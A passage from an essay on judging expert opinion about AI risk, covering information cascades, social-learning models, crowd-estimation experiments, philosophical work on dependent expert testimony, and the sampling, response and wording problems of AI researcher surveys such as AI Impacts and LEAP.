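3. The third person sees two signatures. The first reveals favourable evidence, and the second is more likely to have come from favourable evidence than from a coin toss. Together they outweigh her own evidence even if it is unfavourable, so she signs whatever she privately knows.
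4. The fourth person realises that the third would have signed in any case, and learns nothing from her signature. He is in the same position as she was, so he signs too, and so does everyone after him.

Two refusals at the start also produce a cascade of refusals. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. In this example, the chance that a cascade has begun by the time four people have chosen is about 96%.

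The formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues imply that about 25% of the cascades in this example are wrong, while a person relying only on her own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time. A list of a thousand signatures is therefore barely more reliable than one person's opinion, although the signatories together hold enough evidence to settle the question almost beyond doubt. If just eleven people voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right about 92% of the time.

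Cascades are also fragile, because everyone in the model knows that the agreement rests on the first few choices. A little new public evidence, or one person with better private evidence, can reverse it. If people could see their predecessors' evidence as well as their choices, each new person would add to the shared evidence, and enough contrary evidence would change the group's behaviour.

The debate about extinction is hard to describe as a cascade, because experts on AI don't form their views in a fixed order, most of them give reasons, and many took their positions years before the latest controversy. Open letters are closer to the model, since readers see names but not the evidence behind them, and late signatories can often see who has already signed. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of this research,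 concluded that watching others can pool information efficiently or stop learning altogether. Much depends on how much of their knowledge people can pass on, which is very little when they only sign a letter.

### When everyone listens to the same person

Researchers also talk to each other and gradually adjust their views. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) studies a simple model of this process, which the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate equal to the truth plus an independent random error. In every round, she replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people she listens to, who may include herself. If everyone is connected to everyone else, at least indirectly, all the estimates converge on one number.

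The consensus is an average of the starting estimates, weighted by each person's influence. A person's influence is the sum of her listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives her, so she gains more from one influential listener than from several obscure ones. Golub and Jackson proved that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. If that influence stays above some fixed level, that member's error remains in the consensus however many people join.

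A person can have outsized influence even if she listens carefully to everybody. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, one woman exchanges views with all the others, while the others exchange views only with her. Everyone gives their own opinion the same weight as each opinion they hear. The starting estimate of the woman at the centre still has a third of the influence over the final consensus. Her share would also be a third in a group of a million, and by the formula for unequal influence, either group counts as about nine people.

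A small group can distort a consensus as much as one person can if everyone pays it some attention, even indirectly. An engineer who never reads interviews with company executives may still get part of her view of the future from colleagues who do. Golub and Jackson also found that how quickly people reach a consensus is not necessarily related to its accuracy, so rapid agreement after a new model appears is not evidence that the view is correct.

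In their model, everyone starts with an estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this assumption, and the final view may then reflect only a fraction of the available evidence, even in networks where it would have reflected all of it in the original model. People without an opinion adopt the first one that reaches them and then pass it on as if it were another estimate. Many members of the public, and some politicians, seem to form their views on AI this way, which gives an advantage to whoever reaches them first.

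People in both models are more naive than most researchers, since none of them notice when they have heard the same argument five times from the same original source. But they also all start with unbiased and independent evidence, which is an optimistic assumption. If the starting errors have a common cause, spreading influence equally will not remove them. The result is a reason to worry about concentrated influence, but it does not guarantee that a field without star researchers will find the truth.

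### What happens when people see each other's estimates

In laboratory experiments, people move towards the opinions they see, but results are mixed on whether this makes the group less accurate. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, every individual answer for others, and nothing about the others' answers for the rest. They earned money for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

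When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the error of the group's estimate did not fall significantly. As the range of estimates narrowed, the true answer also tended to end up near its edge or outside it, instead of near the middle. Someone who consulted the group would therefore find more agreement but not a more accurate answer.

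However, the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. A later reanalysis of the Zurich data found this improvement. The students had learned from each other, but their average was no more useful to an outsider.

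Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the pattern of connections matters. They recruited 1,360 people online, put them in groups of 40, and paid them according to how accurately they estimated things such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone answered alone first and then had two chances to revise. In 13 decentralised groups, each member saw the average estimate of four others. In 13 centralised groups, one randomly chosen member was connected to everybody, and the rest saw only that person's estimate. In the other eight groups, members saw no one else's answers.

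The spread of estimates in the decentralised groups fell by 43%, as expected from the Zurich study. But individual error fell too, by 23%, and the error of the group's average fell by about 10%. The average improved in 12 of the 13 groups. People without social information barely improved, and their group averages did not improve significantly. The gain seems to have come from people who started close to the truth. They changed their answers less than others did, even after allowing for how far each person started from her neighbours, so they gradually pulled the group towards them.

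In the centralised groups, the outcome depended on one person's first guess. The error of the average fell by 43% when that guess lay on the side that would pull the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it lay on the other side. Across all the centralised groups, the average did not reliably improve.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, argues that the Zurich study was too small to detect a gain of this size, which seems plausible. It is less clear whether the benefit of decentralised influence carries over to arguments about AI, because it depends on accurate people being more stubborn than inaccurate ones. That held when people made estimates about sweets in a jar, but on the chance of human extinction, the most stubborn people may just be the most committed. There is some evidence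 of a benefit among professionals. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports 84 group trials with a pool of 2,941 practising clinicians, in which sharing information in this structured way reduced errors. However, these clinicians were judging cases on which medicine already had an accepted answer.

Decentralised groups do not always do better, either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in all. Concentrated influence tended to help when the first estimates included a few wildly high ones. A handful of absurd guesses can ruin a simple average, and a person chosen at random for the central position is unlikely to have made one of them. Estimates about AI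 also include extremes . But nobody chooses the prominent voices in AI at random. If dramatic opinions attract publicity, people with extreme views are more likely than others to end up at the centre, and the advantage that Almaatouq and colleagues found could disappear. (An outsider who worries about absurd guesses can take the median instead.)

### Does a follower's agreement count?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in a 2001 paper on how novices can choose between experts, imagined a guru whose disciples believe whatever he tells them. A novice who already knows the guru's opinion gains no further evidence for it by learning that a thousand disciples share it, because they would share it even if it were false.

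Goldman put this in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 80%. Once she has endorsed a claim, a disciple who always repeats what she says will endorse it whether it is true or false. His endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 80% however many such disciples agree. An endorsement from a second expert who was just as good and fully independent would raise it to 94%.

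A follower can also fall between these cases. If he accepts 90% of the expert's true claims but only 60% of her false ones, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability to about 86%. On Goldman's account, a second opinion adds evidence if, given what the first person said, the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The second opinion does not have to be wholly independent of the first.

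David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers may be discriminating about whom they follow. Someone who can't judge claims about neural networks may be good at judging researchers by how they treat critics or whether their earlier predictions came true. If many such people have separately chosen to follow the same researcher, their choice is evidence that the researcher is reliable. The objection is fair, but the choice is only indirect evidence for the researcher's claim. A novice who already has a good record of the researcher's past predictions learns little more from the followers' choice, and nothing if they chose him because he was famous.

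Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that two people can rely on the same source and still each contribute something, as long as they watch for signs that it is unreliable and would stop trusting it if they found any. If an engineer accepts a published claim about what AI can do, but would have rejected it had it clashed with her daily work, her agreement contributes something, unlike that of disciples who believe whatever their guru says. Lackey doubted that someone who did no such checking should count as an expert.

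Lackey's engineer would pass Goldman's test, because she is more likely to accept the claim if it is true than if it is false. Lackey and Goldman differ mainly over how common the guru's disciples are among real experts. In AI there are probably few complete disciples, since researchers are trained to look for faults in each other's work. But they can do the checking Lackey describes only when they have evidence to check a claim against. A researcher may quickly learn from her daily work whether a coding tool is as good as its makers claim. She learns almost nothing from it about whether a system much smarter than people would obey them, so even a careful researcher may be little more than a follower on that question.

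### Signs that experts depend on each other

Outsiders can't calculate ρ for most of the questions they care about, but they can look for its causes. The easiest to find is a common source. For example, the researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as does the finding that 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. A reader who sees these figures in separate documents is still seeing evidence from only one survey. Tracing citations to their source takes patience but no expertise in AI.

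A shared mistake is stronger evidence of a common source than a shared correct answer. Two students could learn independently that Paris is the capital of France, but if both give the same wrong date for an obscure treaty, one probably copied from the other or both used the same bad book. Likewise, if several experts repeat the same misquotation or wrong figure, the reader has reason to suspect that other parts of their case also share a source.

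It can also help to check what someone said before the latest publicity. Paul Christiano, for example, was working on AI safety long before Jacob Coxon's post. But people who were worried early may still have relied on the same few arguments if they formed their views in the same small community.

A common teacher can pass on methods and assumptions that students rarely question, but the effect varies by subject. Yann LeCun worked in Geoffrey Hinton's research group early in his career, so their early agreement on neural networks was less independent than it looked. But Hinton's influence did not determine LeCun's views on AI risk.

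People with a **common employer** see the same unpublished results and often have the same financial interests, in addition to any shared culture. Ten employees of one frontier lab who expect rapid progress may all be relying on one internal test. Their agreement could still be useful, because outsiders have no access to that test, but another ten colleagues who agreed would add little. Someone at a rival company who reached the same view from different tests would add more.

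A shared benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to compare models, is easy to overlook because the people who rely on it may have no other connection. If the tasks in a popular benchmark are tidier than real work, everyone who extrapolates from its scores will expect AI to transform real work too soon. An economist who reaches a similar forecast from companies' hiring records could give an outsider more new evidence than another AI researcher who relies on the same benchmark, even though she knows far less about AI.

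## How surveys find out what practitioners think

Surveys are the best way to learn what ordinary practitioners believe, because surveyors choose whom to ask instead of waiting to see who speaks up. But every result depends partly on whom they invite, who replies (only a minority do), how the questions are worded, and how thousands of answers are condensed into a headline. Any of these can introduce a larger error than the usual margin of error, which covers only chance variation in who is sampled.

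### Who is on the list

Nobody keeps a register of AI practitioners, so surveyors have to build a sampling frame, the list of people from which they choose whom to invite. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group with a particular interest in existential risk, looked for everyone who had recently published at five leading conferences or in one journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people.

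In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed a wider group. They randomly selected and invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers in a large online archive, including engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, but 32 people said it did not involve AI at all.

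The London team also describes three smaller surveys. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard questioned 2,352 scientists found through a database of published articles. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, received responses from 475 of its members, and the Pew Research Center received responses from 1,013 people it classed as AI experts.

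None of these lists would reliably include an engineer who trains models at a frontier lab but publishes nothing and belongs to no society, though she is as much a practitioner as any professor. University staff dominate the London survey, so its pooled figures mostly describe academics, who differ from company employees on some questions. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the problem to grow as research moves into companies that have reasons to keep quiet. People who think a field won't make progress seldom make a career in it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

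The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same leading experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public, rather than trying to sample the whole field. A panel of prominent experts is weak evidence of what the average practitioner thinks, but it is a good way to see whether informed people are changing their minds.

| Survey | Date | People asked | Answers analysed | One pooled result |
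|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 | Median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers in an online archive | 4,260 | 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks |
| AAAI | Published 2025 | Members of the society | 475 | 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI |
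| Pew | Published 2025 | People Pew classed as AI experts | 1,013 | Experts, like the public, wanted more regulation |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | Authors in a database of articles | 2,352 | 41% saw both high risks and high benefits |
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Recruited experts and superforecasters | 264 who had also answered in 2025 | Experts' average forecast put AI's impact by 2040 near that of electricity |
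| Existential-risk summit | February 2026 | People attending | 59 | Median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |

AI Impacts also ran its survey in 2016, 2022 and 2024. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025, a long delay in a field where forecasts can become obsolete within a year.

The summit in the last row shows how much the choice of list can matter. Its organisers surveyed leaders and well-known thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median of 25% is five times that of AI Impacts' researchers, even though the summit's question covered only the years before 2100 and AI Impacts' main question had no deadline. AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, but most of the gap probably comes from who was surveyed, since people who think the danger is small have little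 reason to attend such a summit.

The groups in that comparison were asked differently worded questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares three groups' agreement with the same text, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the people who came to a Harvard talk on the subject in March 2026. Growing alarm over time can't explain why the students agreed less than the voters, because the students were surveyed later.

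### Who replies

Most people invited to take a survey don't respond. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who respond differ from those who don't, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

About half of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. For the main version of the question, which 1,321 people answered, the usual margin of error is less than three percentage points. But only 15% of the researchers invited took part. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 8%, if all the others would have answered below 5%, to about 93%, if all of them would have answered 5% or more.

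Neither extreme is believable, but a much smaller bias could still change the headline figure. If researchers who give at least 5% were twice as likely to reply as those who give less, they could make up half of the respondents while being only a third of the researchers. The true median would then be below 5%. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) described this kind of bias, arguing that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks and so may never have opened the survey.

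Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied to such criticism in detail in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). The invitation did not mention risk and described the topic as "the future of AI progress". Her team offered $50 for completing the survey and sent many reminders, to give people with no special interest a reason to answer. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit on seeing the word "extinction".

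Grace's strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. For these respondents, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so AI safety specialists cannot have produced the median on their own.

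This evidence makes it unlikely that the results are heavily biased by worried people being more willing to take part. It is weaker evidence about people who refuse because they dislike the whole exercise. In 2024 AI Impacts offered people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why, and only 12 out of tens of thousands did. One objected that such surveys draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems, and another that they help campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve answers are too few to show how common either objection is.

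AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited, so their lower response rate had little effect on the pooled results. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected advanced AI sooner and thought extinction more likely. Their underrepresentation would make the survey understate concern.

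The London team did less to limit non-response. It sent two reminders and offered no payment, and it acknowledges that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be typical. The two surveys' reported response rates count different things. The London team's 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis are only 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, and 14% of those invited reached the last one. AI Impacts had the higher rate on any of these measures, although a higher response rate does not guarantee a smaller bias.

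### How wording moves the answers

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or form of a question, and the 2023 survey contains a large one. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks. For occupations, DailyAI reported a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

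The date given for machines being able to do every job should be no later than the date for machines beating people at every task, because a job consists of tasks. Slow adoption by employers can't explain why it was later, because both questions were about what machines would be able to do, whether or not anyone used them. Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain it either, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

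Earlier questions may have affected the answers. The second group first gave dates for particular occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which may have brought hard cases to mind. "Every task" is more abstract, and people may picture well-defined problems that AI already handles well.

Most researchers probably have no settled date in mind and work one out while they fill in the form. Their answers are also unstable over time. In the 2022 survey the two dates were 2060 and 2164, so within a year they moved forward by 13 and 48 years, to 2047 and 2116. Some of that change may be due to who was asked, because in 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from only two conferences. A writer can make the field look confident of rapid progress by quoting only 2047, or relaxed by quoting only 2116. The gap between the two dates gives a better sense than either one of how little researchers know.

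Answers to questions about extinction also depend on wording, though less so. AI Impacts used three versions and again assigned them at random. In the main version, respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another version added the words "within the next 100 years". The median answer to both was 5%. The third covered only such outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. Because this question was narrower than the main one, its median should have been no higher. Describing a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

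Grace treats the similarity of these medians as a sign that the result is robust, and it is robust in that no version produced a median near zero. But every version asked for a percentage, and the form of the answer can matter too. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than other people's.

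If that happened to AI researchers, the 5% would mean very little. Grace doubts that it would happen. She argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who had not. Her first argument is convincing for people who already have a tiny number in mind, but not for people who have no number in mind, because a blank box for a percentage and an example about lightning both influence their answers.

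### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

AI Impacts' 5% median is an estimate of the probability of extinction, while the roughly 3% from the London survey is the share of respondents who named existential risk as their main worry, so the two figures don't conflict. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about criminals using AI, no one in the London survey would have named extinction as their main worry.

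Many survey respondents are optimistic about AI but also see serious risks. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimists who also saw a substantial chance of disaster. The largest group in Bao and colleagues' survey likewise expected both high risks and high benefits.

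The 3% figure also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. People answered in their own words, and researchers then assigned each answer to up to three of 51 categories. "Existential risk" received 3.4%, but "alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI in line with human wishes, was a separate category with 4.0%. The researchers also had separate categories for "advanced AI" (2.0%), "disempowerment" (1.0%) and "safety" (1.6%), which included an answer that AGI was coming before people were ready.

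These five categories add up to 12%, more than the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest single category. That total overstates concern about extinction, because some answers fall into more than one category and a person can worry about controlling AI without expecting a catastrophe. A fair comparison would also combine the categories for harmful use, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The London team's main finding therefore still holds, since far more researchers named harmful uses of AI than anything close to extinction, although the "only 3%" figure is low partly because its category is narrow.

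The surveys' findings on AGI are also compatible, although they seem to conflict. About three-quarters of the AAAI's respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, while half of the London respondents agreed that it was inevitable. A researcher could give both answers if they expect AGI to arrive eventually through methods that nobody has invented yet.

Many people see only the headlines about a survey, not its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on the idea that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was a median, and reporting it as what "researchers think" hid how widely their opinions varied. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction,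 while many others gave almost none.

The 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of it refers to literal extinction, and that the proportion may be low, because some respondents wrote about other disasters. Even an accurate summary can hide an important distinction. For example, the majority in the November 2026 survey that Sandle reported combined people who want to slow frontier development with people who want to stop it.

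### The quarrel over probability questions

Besides objecting to the wording of AI Impacts' questions, O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also think such questions hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science, and leave no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and chose its questions accordingly.

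Grace defends the survey while agreeing that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. She argues that governments that regulate AI, or decide not to, are already relying on a guess about its future, and she would rather they used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. People also used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. The survey shows that some researchers are, whether or not the worry is justified.

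That last argument is the strongest, because it concerns representativeness rather than reliability. The charge that probability questions hide variety is only partly fair, since AI Impacts published the full range of answers and the variety is lost when headlines report the median. The 2023 survey also asked about other dangers, and more than half of respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, which is close to what the London survey found.

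O'Donovan and colleagues make a stronger argument about the assumptions built into a question. Few people have a probability of extinction in mind until someone asks for one, and asking makes the subject look like a standard part of expert opinion on AI. Their own question has the opposite bias. It allows only "one thing" as an answer, so almost any danger gets a small share, and a danger that every researcher ranked second would get zero. O'Donovan and colleagues then present the result as a corrective to the field of AI safety and as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology", although respondents never chose that description, which comes from an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

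Other surveyors also choose questions that interest them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) asked foreign policy experts how power over AI would be distributed in 2035. Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace. These experts know a great deal about governments, but most have presumably never trained a model. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that 97.6% of 250 respondents expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that respondents had imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so anyone who expected AI to help at all could have agreed.

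None of this requires dishonesty. Grace finds it implausible that her team would spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias to please its funders, and there is no evidence that it did. The choice of topic is a subtler influence that surveyors may not notice. People who disagree about AI can partly remedy this by writing the questions together. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* has Narayanan as a co-author, along with Karger and Philip Tetlock, who are known for their work on forecasting.

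### When a share of votes becomes a probability

Even that panel's results led to a dispute over reporting. For the first results, in November 2025, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match to what had happened. The average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%. Critics objected to treating this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, because the experts had predicted how the panel's votes would be divided.

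A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Let *p* be the probability that progress really is rapid. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would then call it rapid, and *b* the share that would call it rapid even if it were not. The share an expert should expect is:

Expected share = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If the panel would always recognise the right scenario, *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%, so an expected share of 23% means a probability of 23%. If 90% would recognise rapid progress and 10% would see it where there was none, the same answer implies a probability of about 16%. With 70% and 20%, the probability falls to 6%. An expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still answer 23% if she expected that share of the panel to see rapid progress anyway.

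The Institute had a good reason to involve the panel's later judgement, because "rapid progress" has no official definition and somebody has to decide whether it has happened before anyone can score the forecasts. Treating votes as probabilities is also fairly harmless when the outcome is obvious. But the scenarios described many abilities at once, and a world that matched only part of a description would probably split the vote. The critics were therefore right that the figure needed to be quoted with its full wording.

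### Reading a survey result

An outsider can catch most of these problems without any statistics by looking for the answers to a few questions:

- Whom did the surveyors invite, and which practitioners could not have been on the list?
- What share of them finished the survey, and what do the surveyors know about the rest?
- What were the exact words of the question, and did another wording give a different answer?
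- Is the number a probability, a date or a share of people, and does it depend on a condition?
- In which month did people answer?
- Who chose the questions, and could someone who rejected their assumptions still give a sensible answer?

In LEAP's eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), for example, respondents placed AI on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

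The same people had answered the question in the summer of 2025, so any change comes from revised opinions, not a new sample. The panel became somewhat more impressed by AI over the next nine months. The average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, while 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 42% of the public. In Pew's survey, published a year earlier, the figures were 56% for experts and 17% for the public. The samples, dates and answer options all differed, and members of the public who join a monthly panel about AI may not be typical. The apparent gap between experts and the public therefore depends heavily on which members of the public are surveyed.

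The Forecasting Research Institute summarised another result by saying that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The question behind it was more complicated. It asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. For this purpose AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.)

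This question asks for a probability, so it avoids the earlier confusion with shares of votes. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. The 2050 date is the point by which AGI is as likely as not if it does arrive before 2100, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' dates also imply a chance of about 60% by 2065. Medians from many people don't combine exactly, but these answers probably imply a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s, several years later than the headline suggests.

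## What researchers believe their colleagues think

Reporters who want to know what researchers in a field think often just ask one of them. The answer expresses a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. It can be wrong even if the researcher is honest and knows her subject well, because she has to infer her colleagues' opinions from the people she talks to, the papers she reads and what she sees online.

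When many people make the same mistake, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately reject a view that they think most others hold. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found an example among university students, who were on average less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed other students were. Students see each other drinking at parties but seldom hear each other's doubts, so each doubter thinks she is unusual and keeps quiet too. She still holds to her own judgement, unlike people in a cascade, who set theirs aside.

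The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who have surveyed their own profession, suggested that a field's received wisdom may reflect "what most people think most people think". If so, a journalist could report the received wisdom accurately and still misinform readers about what people in the field believe.

### A survey of language researchers

The best evidence on what AI researchers believe their colleagues think comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022, asking for their opinions on controversial questions and for predictions of how many colleagues shared them. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the team analysed the 327 who had co-written at least two papers at NLP's main venues in the previous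 three years. The team counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so its analysis covers about 5% of them.

Respondents agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with each of 32 statements, or took no side. They then predicted what share of the target group would agree at least weakly, by choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the predictions by treating each answer as the midpoint of its range. The figures for actual agreement leave out people who took no side.

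| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| One of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% |
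| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 38% | 50% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% |

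The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. The average respondent thought the field was about evenly split, not that most colleagues believed in scaling, so this isn't quite pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. The statement about the most-cited systems of 2030 fits the definition better, because a clear majority agreed with it but respondents predicted on average that most would disagree.

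Respondents predicted their colleagues' views on AGI almost exactly, but opinion was divided fairly evenly on both AGI statements, so someone who knew nothing and guessed 50% would also have come close. The prediction about catastrophe is better evidence that researchers knew their colleagues' views, because it was accurate about a minority opinion.

The 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, about 21 percentage points, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5 points. A researcher who is certain about what others in her field think may therefore be no more reliable than one who is unsure.

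### Did loud voices cause the gaps?

Michael and colleagues suspected that talks, panels and social media amplify people who are already prominent or controversial. Respondents' errors about scaling fit this explanation well. They overestimated support for the strong claim about scaling, and underestimated how many colleagues wanted more linguistics or thought the field too focused on scale. They also expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer to a question about where the next decade's most influential advances would come from. The most popular answer, with 33%, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, which only 12% had expected to come first.

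However, people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, as Michael and colleagues pointed out. On 23 of the 32 statements, the average prediction was closer to 50% than the true figure was. Guessing could account for all of the largest gap, which was on the scaling claim. If everyone had chosen the middle range, the average prediction would have been 50%, further from the true 17% than the 47% they gave. But guessing can't explain the error about linguistic structure. Exactly half of the respondents thought that such structure would be necessary, so guessing near the middle should have made the predictions more accurate, yet they were 12 points too low. The error about the systems of 2030 is also hard to explain by guessing, since the average prediction was on the wrong side of 50%.

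The 327 respondents may also have been unusual, in which case their predictions about the whole target group could still be right. For the prediction of 47% to be correct, about 49% of the people who did not answer would have had to accept the scaling claim, nearly three times the share among respondents. A difference that large seems unlikely, but the sample was far from representative. People in the United States made up 58% of it, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional society, and 73% of respondents worked in academia. Company employees were less keen than academics on neighbouring sciences, but 68% of them still wanted more such work, well above the 53% that respondents had predicted for everyone.

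Respondents may also have had the wrong people in mind. Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's authors, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the industry researchers behind much of the early work on scaling had never been closely involved with academic NLP, and that the two groups did not talk to each other much. An academic who kept reading confident claims from company researchers could easily have counted them as colleagues, although many of them may not have published at the venues that defined the target group. Prominent voices would still have distorted her guess about what her colleagues believed, but they would have come from outside the group she was asked about.

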